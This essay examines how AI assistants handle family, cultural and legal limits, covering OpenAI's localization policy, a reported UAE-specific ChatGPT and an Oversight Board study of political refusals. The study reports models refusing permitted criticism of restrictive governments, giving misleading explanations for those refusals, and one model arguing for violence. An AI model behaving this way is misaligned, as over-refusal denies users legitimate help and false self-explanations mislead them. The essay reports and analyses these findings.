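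Families sometimes want an assistant to lie to a relative, for kind reasons. Suppose the grandmother in Melbourne takes a blood thinner for a heart condition that her family has kept from her, and her son has told the smart speaker to call the tablets vitamins. If she asks what they are, the speaker shouldn't say vitamins. Some patients prefer to leave medical news to their relatives, so it can ask whether she wants the details or would rather talk to her doctor. Kazeev and Phan allow an assistant to choose emphasis and timing, as an honest clinician can, but not to make things up.

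If she then asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, the speaker has to warn her that combining it with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, and refer her to a pharmacist. This is safety-critical information, which people need to avoid serious and imminent harm. Local norms can properly affect how an assistant gives it, for example by sending embarrassing information to a phone instead of saying it aloud, but they can't justify withholding it, because she may not get another chance to learn it. The category has to stay narrow, or an assistant could use it as an excuse to lecture people about their diet.

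Serious harm to affected people also needs a threshold. The grandmother may be deeply upset that her granddaughter has a boyfriend, but if such distress counted, the strictest person in any group could veto everyone else's choices. Violence, confinement, persecution and loss of livelihood should count. An assistant should consider how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much its help would add. Giving an address to a violent man may meet the threshold on all three counts, unlike sharing a recipe that offends a neighbour, which meets it on none.

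Basic rights cover some wrongs that cause no injury, such as turning away tenants because of their caste. People can support the same rights for different reasons, as Gabriel's overlapping consensus requires. A short list would include life, freedom from slavery and torture, freedom of religion and expression, equal treatment, privacy and consent to marriage. These rights can conflict, as when one person's free speech exposes another's private life, so applying the list still takes judgment.

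A limit based on rights should restrict what an assistant helps people do to others, not their opinions. The assistant can help the grandmother write to a newspaper that unmarried couples shouldn't live together, but it can't help her withhold her granddaughter's passport.

### OpenAI's red lines and localization policy

The October 2025 Model Spec lists OpenAI's firmest commitments as "red-line principles". In every deployment, OpenAI rules out using its models for severe harms, including violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulation, targeted exclusion, and undermining people's autonomy or participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting privacy. Its further commitments apply only to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

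OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how these rules apply to versions of ChatGPT adapted for particular countries. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also identify any information that has been added.

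| Limit | Kazeev and Phan's floor | OpenAI, all deployments | OpenAI, consumer products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Yes | No red line | Localization can't change them |
| Safety-critical information | Only through accuracy and competence | No red line | Easy access promised |
| Serious harm to others | Left to separate safety boundaries | Severe harms ruled out | The same |
| Basic rights | Not named | Persecution, mass surveillance, exclusion and privacy | The same, with disclosure when local law changes an answer |

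Where OpenAI sets no red line, its other rules still limit what a deployer may do. But a deployer can explicitly override truthfulness and objectivity, as the Catholic school could. In its own consumer products, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity.

Even there, the commitment on localization has an exception for legal compliance. A government can therefore pass a law to get changes that it couldn't get by asking for a more suitable cultural style. Some exception is hard to avoid, since a company that breaks a country's laws may lose its market there, and its staff may be jailed. Democracies require omissions too. Kazeev and Phan cite the European "right to be forgotten", which can require search engines to remove links to information about a person.

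Kazeev and Phan draw the line between leaving something out and asserting something false. If a law requires an omission, a developer can comply honestly by reading the law as narrowly as possible and disclosing the omission. If a gag order forbids a notice in the reply, the developer can publish a general description of the restrictions in each country. If a law requires a false statement, an assistant can often decline the whole topic. If the law also forbids declining, they think the developer must either obey or leave the market.

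OpenAI's announcement is less clear about statements that the law requires. Labeling added information would let readers in such a country recognize an official message, which is much better than leaving it unmarked. But a labeled statement can still be false, and OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a law required a false one.

### Versions for particular governments

The word "localization" covers very different projects. In Estonia, OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on a project for the government of the United Arab Emirates. The chairman of G42, an AI conglomerate, is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser.

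OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source, and the details were still under discussion. The public in the UAE would continue to get the global ChatGPT, with a notice when a request conflicted with Emirati law.

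If the report is right, users' protection depends heavily on who the customer is. OpenAI's consumer commitments don't bind organizations that buy its products, so a civil servant in Abu Dhabi might get politically slanted answers without a notice, while a shopkeeper using ChatGPT across the street would get the notice. The red lines against persecution and mass surveillance would protect both of them, but don't mention a slanted history of the country. A commitment on facts would protect more people if it also covered government versions, or at least required a visible label on them.

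### Ten models and ten governments

A model can also spread a country's restrictions without being specially adapted for that country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether laws against criticizing rulers affect what models write for people elsewhere. The Board independently reviews Meta's content decisions. A trust that Meta endowed funds the Board, but Meta had no role in the research.

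The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in general. They wrote seven requests about each target: a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence and a limerick endorsing it. In March 2026 they sent every request five times to each of ten models from six companies, in English, from an internet address in Australia. After excluding technical failures, they had 13,524 replies. A program labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

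The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and ordinary limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. It is fairly certain that there is a difference, but the confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so it could be much smaller or larger than estimated.

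The models differed greatly. These are the refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A low refusal rate doesn't mean a developer has set the right limits. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every critical flyer and limerick, but it also supplied arguments for violence against the authorities 46% of the time.

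The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group of governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. This doesn't necessarily reflect sympathy for the restrictive governments, because the models mentioned risk in 57% of their 232 answers against protesting them, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive ones. DeepSeek's models were a clearer case, because they advised against protesting Chinese authorities every time they answered that question.

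The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once stating that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the Thai king, it cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that no model's account of its own behaviour is reliable, so even this explanation, which sounds more candid, can't be relied on.

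The Board couldn't determine whether the refusals came from the training data, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, one of the Board members who led the study, adds that carelessness could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

Some details count against a simple legal explanation. The models refused about 24% of requests concerning Taiwan, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive places, even though Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism. Their refusals may have reflected political sensitivity more than law. Google's two models also behaved quite differently from each other, which would be odd if the company had given both the same rule about foreign laws.

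The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and named the place, so a model had good reason to suppose that the flyer was for use in Thailand. Nothing in the prompt mentioned Australia. The prompt therefore didn't test the Board's conclusion that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against China or Saudi Arabia might get less help, though that conclusion is plausible. A prompt about a rally in Brisbane would show whether models are protecting people at risk or applying foreign restrictions where nobody is at risk.

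The study was also limited to a few prompts and ten hand-picked places. It tested models through a programming interface with the cloud companies' extra filters switched off, so an ordinary chatbot may behave differently. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The results are strong evidence that this problem existed in several widely used models, but weaker evidence about any assistant on sale now.

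The Board relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a nonbinding standard for companies, when law and rights conflict. Under Principle 23, companies should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" when they face conflicting requirements. In practice, this means looking for the least restrictive way to comply. For example, social media companies have sometimes blocked a post only in the country whose law forbids it. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users which country's restriction affected an answer.

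### Choosing among four responses

A limit doesn't always call for a refusal. An assistant has at least four responses available:

| Response | When it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | The people affected are adults who agree, or nobody faces serious harm |
| Comply with notice | The request is acceptable, but somebody may not know about a risk or a legal restriction |
| Describe without helping | The subject is legitimate to learn about, but practical help would contribute to serious harm |
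| Refuse | Even a partial answer would contribute to serious harm or violate someone's basic rights |

Suppose a mother asks for a message introducing her 27-year-old daughter to another family with a view to marriage, and both the daughter and the man have agreed to meet. The assistant should write the message in whatever style the families expect, without adding a paragraph on romantic love. If the daughter thinks the meeting is purely social, the assistant can still draft the invitation but should suggest that her mother tell her the purpose. If the daughter has already said no, the assistant shouldn't write messages to wear her down, but it can explain how such introductions usually work and that refusal is a normal part of them. If the daughter is fifteen and her mother wants to arrange the wedding, the assistant should refuse to help.

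In another family, a 22-year-old woman has left home after refusing to marry, and her father asks the assistant to find her address. The assistant should refuse, even if it is common in his community for fathers to bring daughters home. OpenAI's privacy rule forbids giving out private information about people even if it is available online. The assistant also shouldn't help with parts of the search, such as identifying the street in one of her photographs or writing to her employer as if from a friend.

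The father may be frightened for her and mean no harm, but the assistant can't tell, and a mistake could lead to her death. The assistant can help him ask the police to check on her, since they can confirm that she is safe without telling him where she is. It can also offer to draft a letter that an organization could pass on if she chooses to receive it.

The same protest flyer can call for different responses in different places. Suppose a student in Melbourne wants a flyer criticizing Thailand's king for a rally outside the Thai consulate. The assistant should write it. OpenAI allows political content for a general audience whatever its target, except messages designed to exploit the fears of a particular group. Thai law also has no authority over a rally in Australia. If a Thai classmate will be handing out the flyers, a short warning is useful because she could face trouble when she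 next goes home.

In Bangkok, a flyer that only opposes higher bus fares needs no special treatment, but one that insults the king can bring up to fifteen years in prison for each offence, and anyone handing it out would also be at risk. If Thai law doesn't require the company providing the assistant to refuse, the assistant should explain this risk before writing anything. An adult who understands it and still wants a peaceful flyer should get one, because the law restricts a basic right and the protesters should decide whether to defy it.

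If the law does require the company to refuse, the assistant should leave out only what the law forbids and say that the law is the reason. It can still help with the protesters' other demands and, as far as the law allows, describe what the law covers and how people have campaigned to change it. It shouldn't claim a general policy against criticizing leaders if it would write the same flyer about King Charles.
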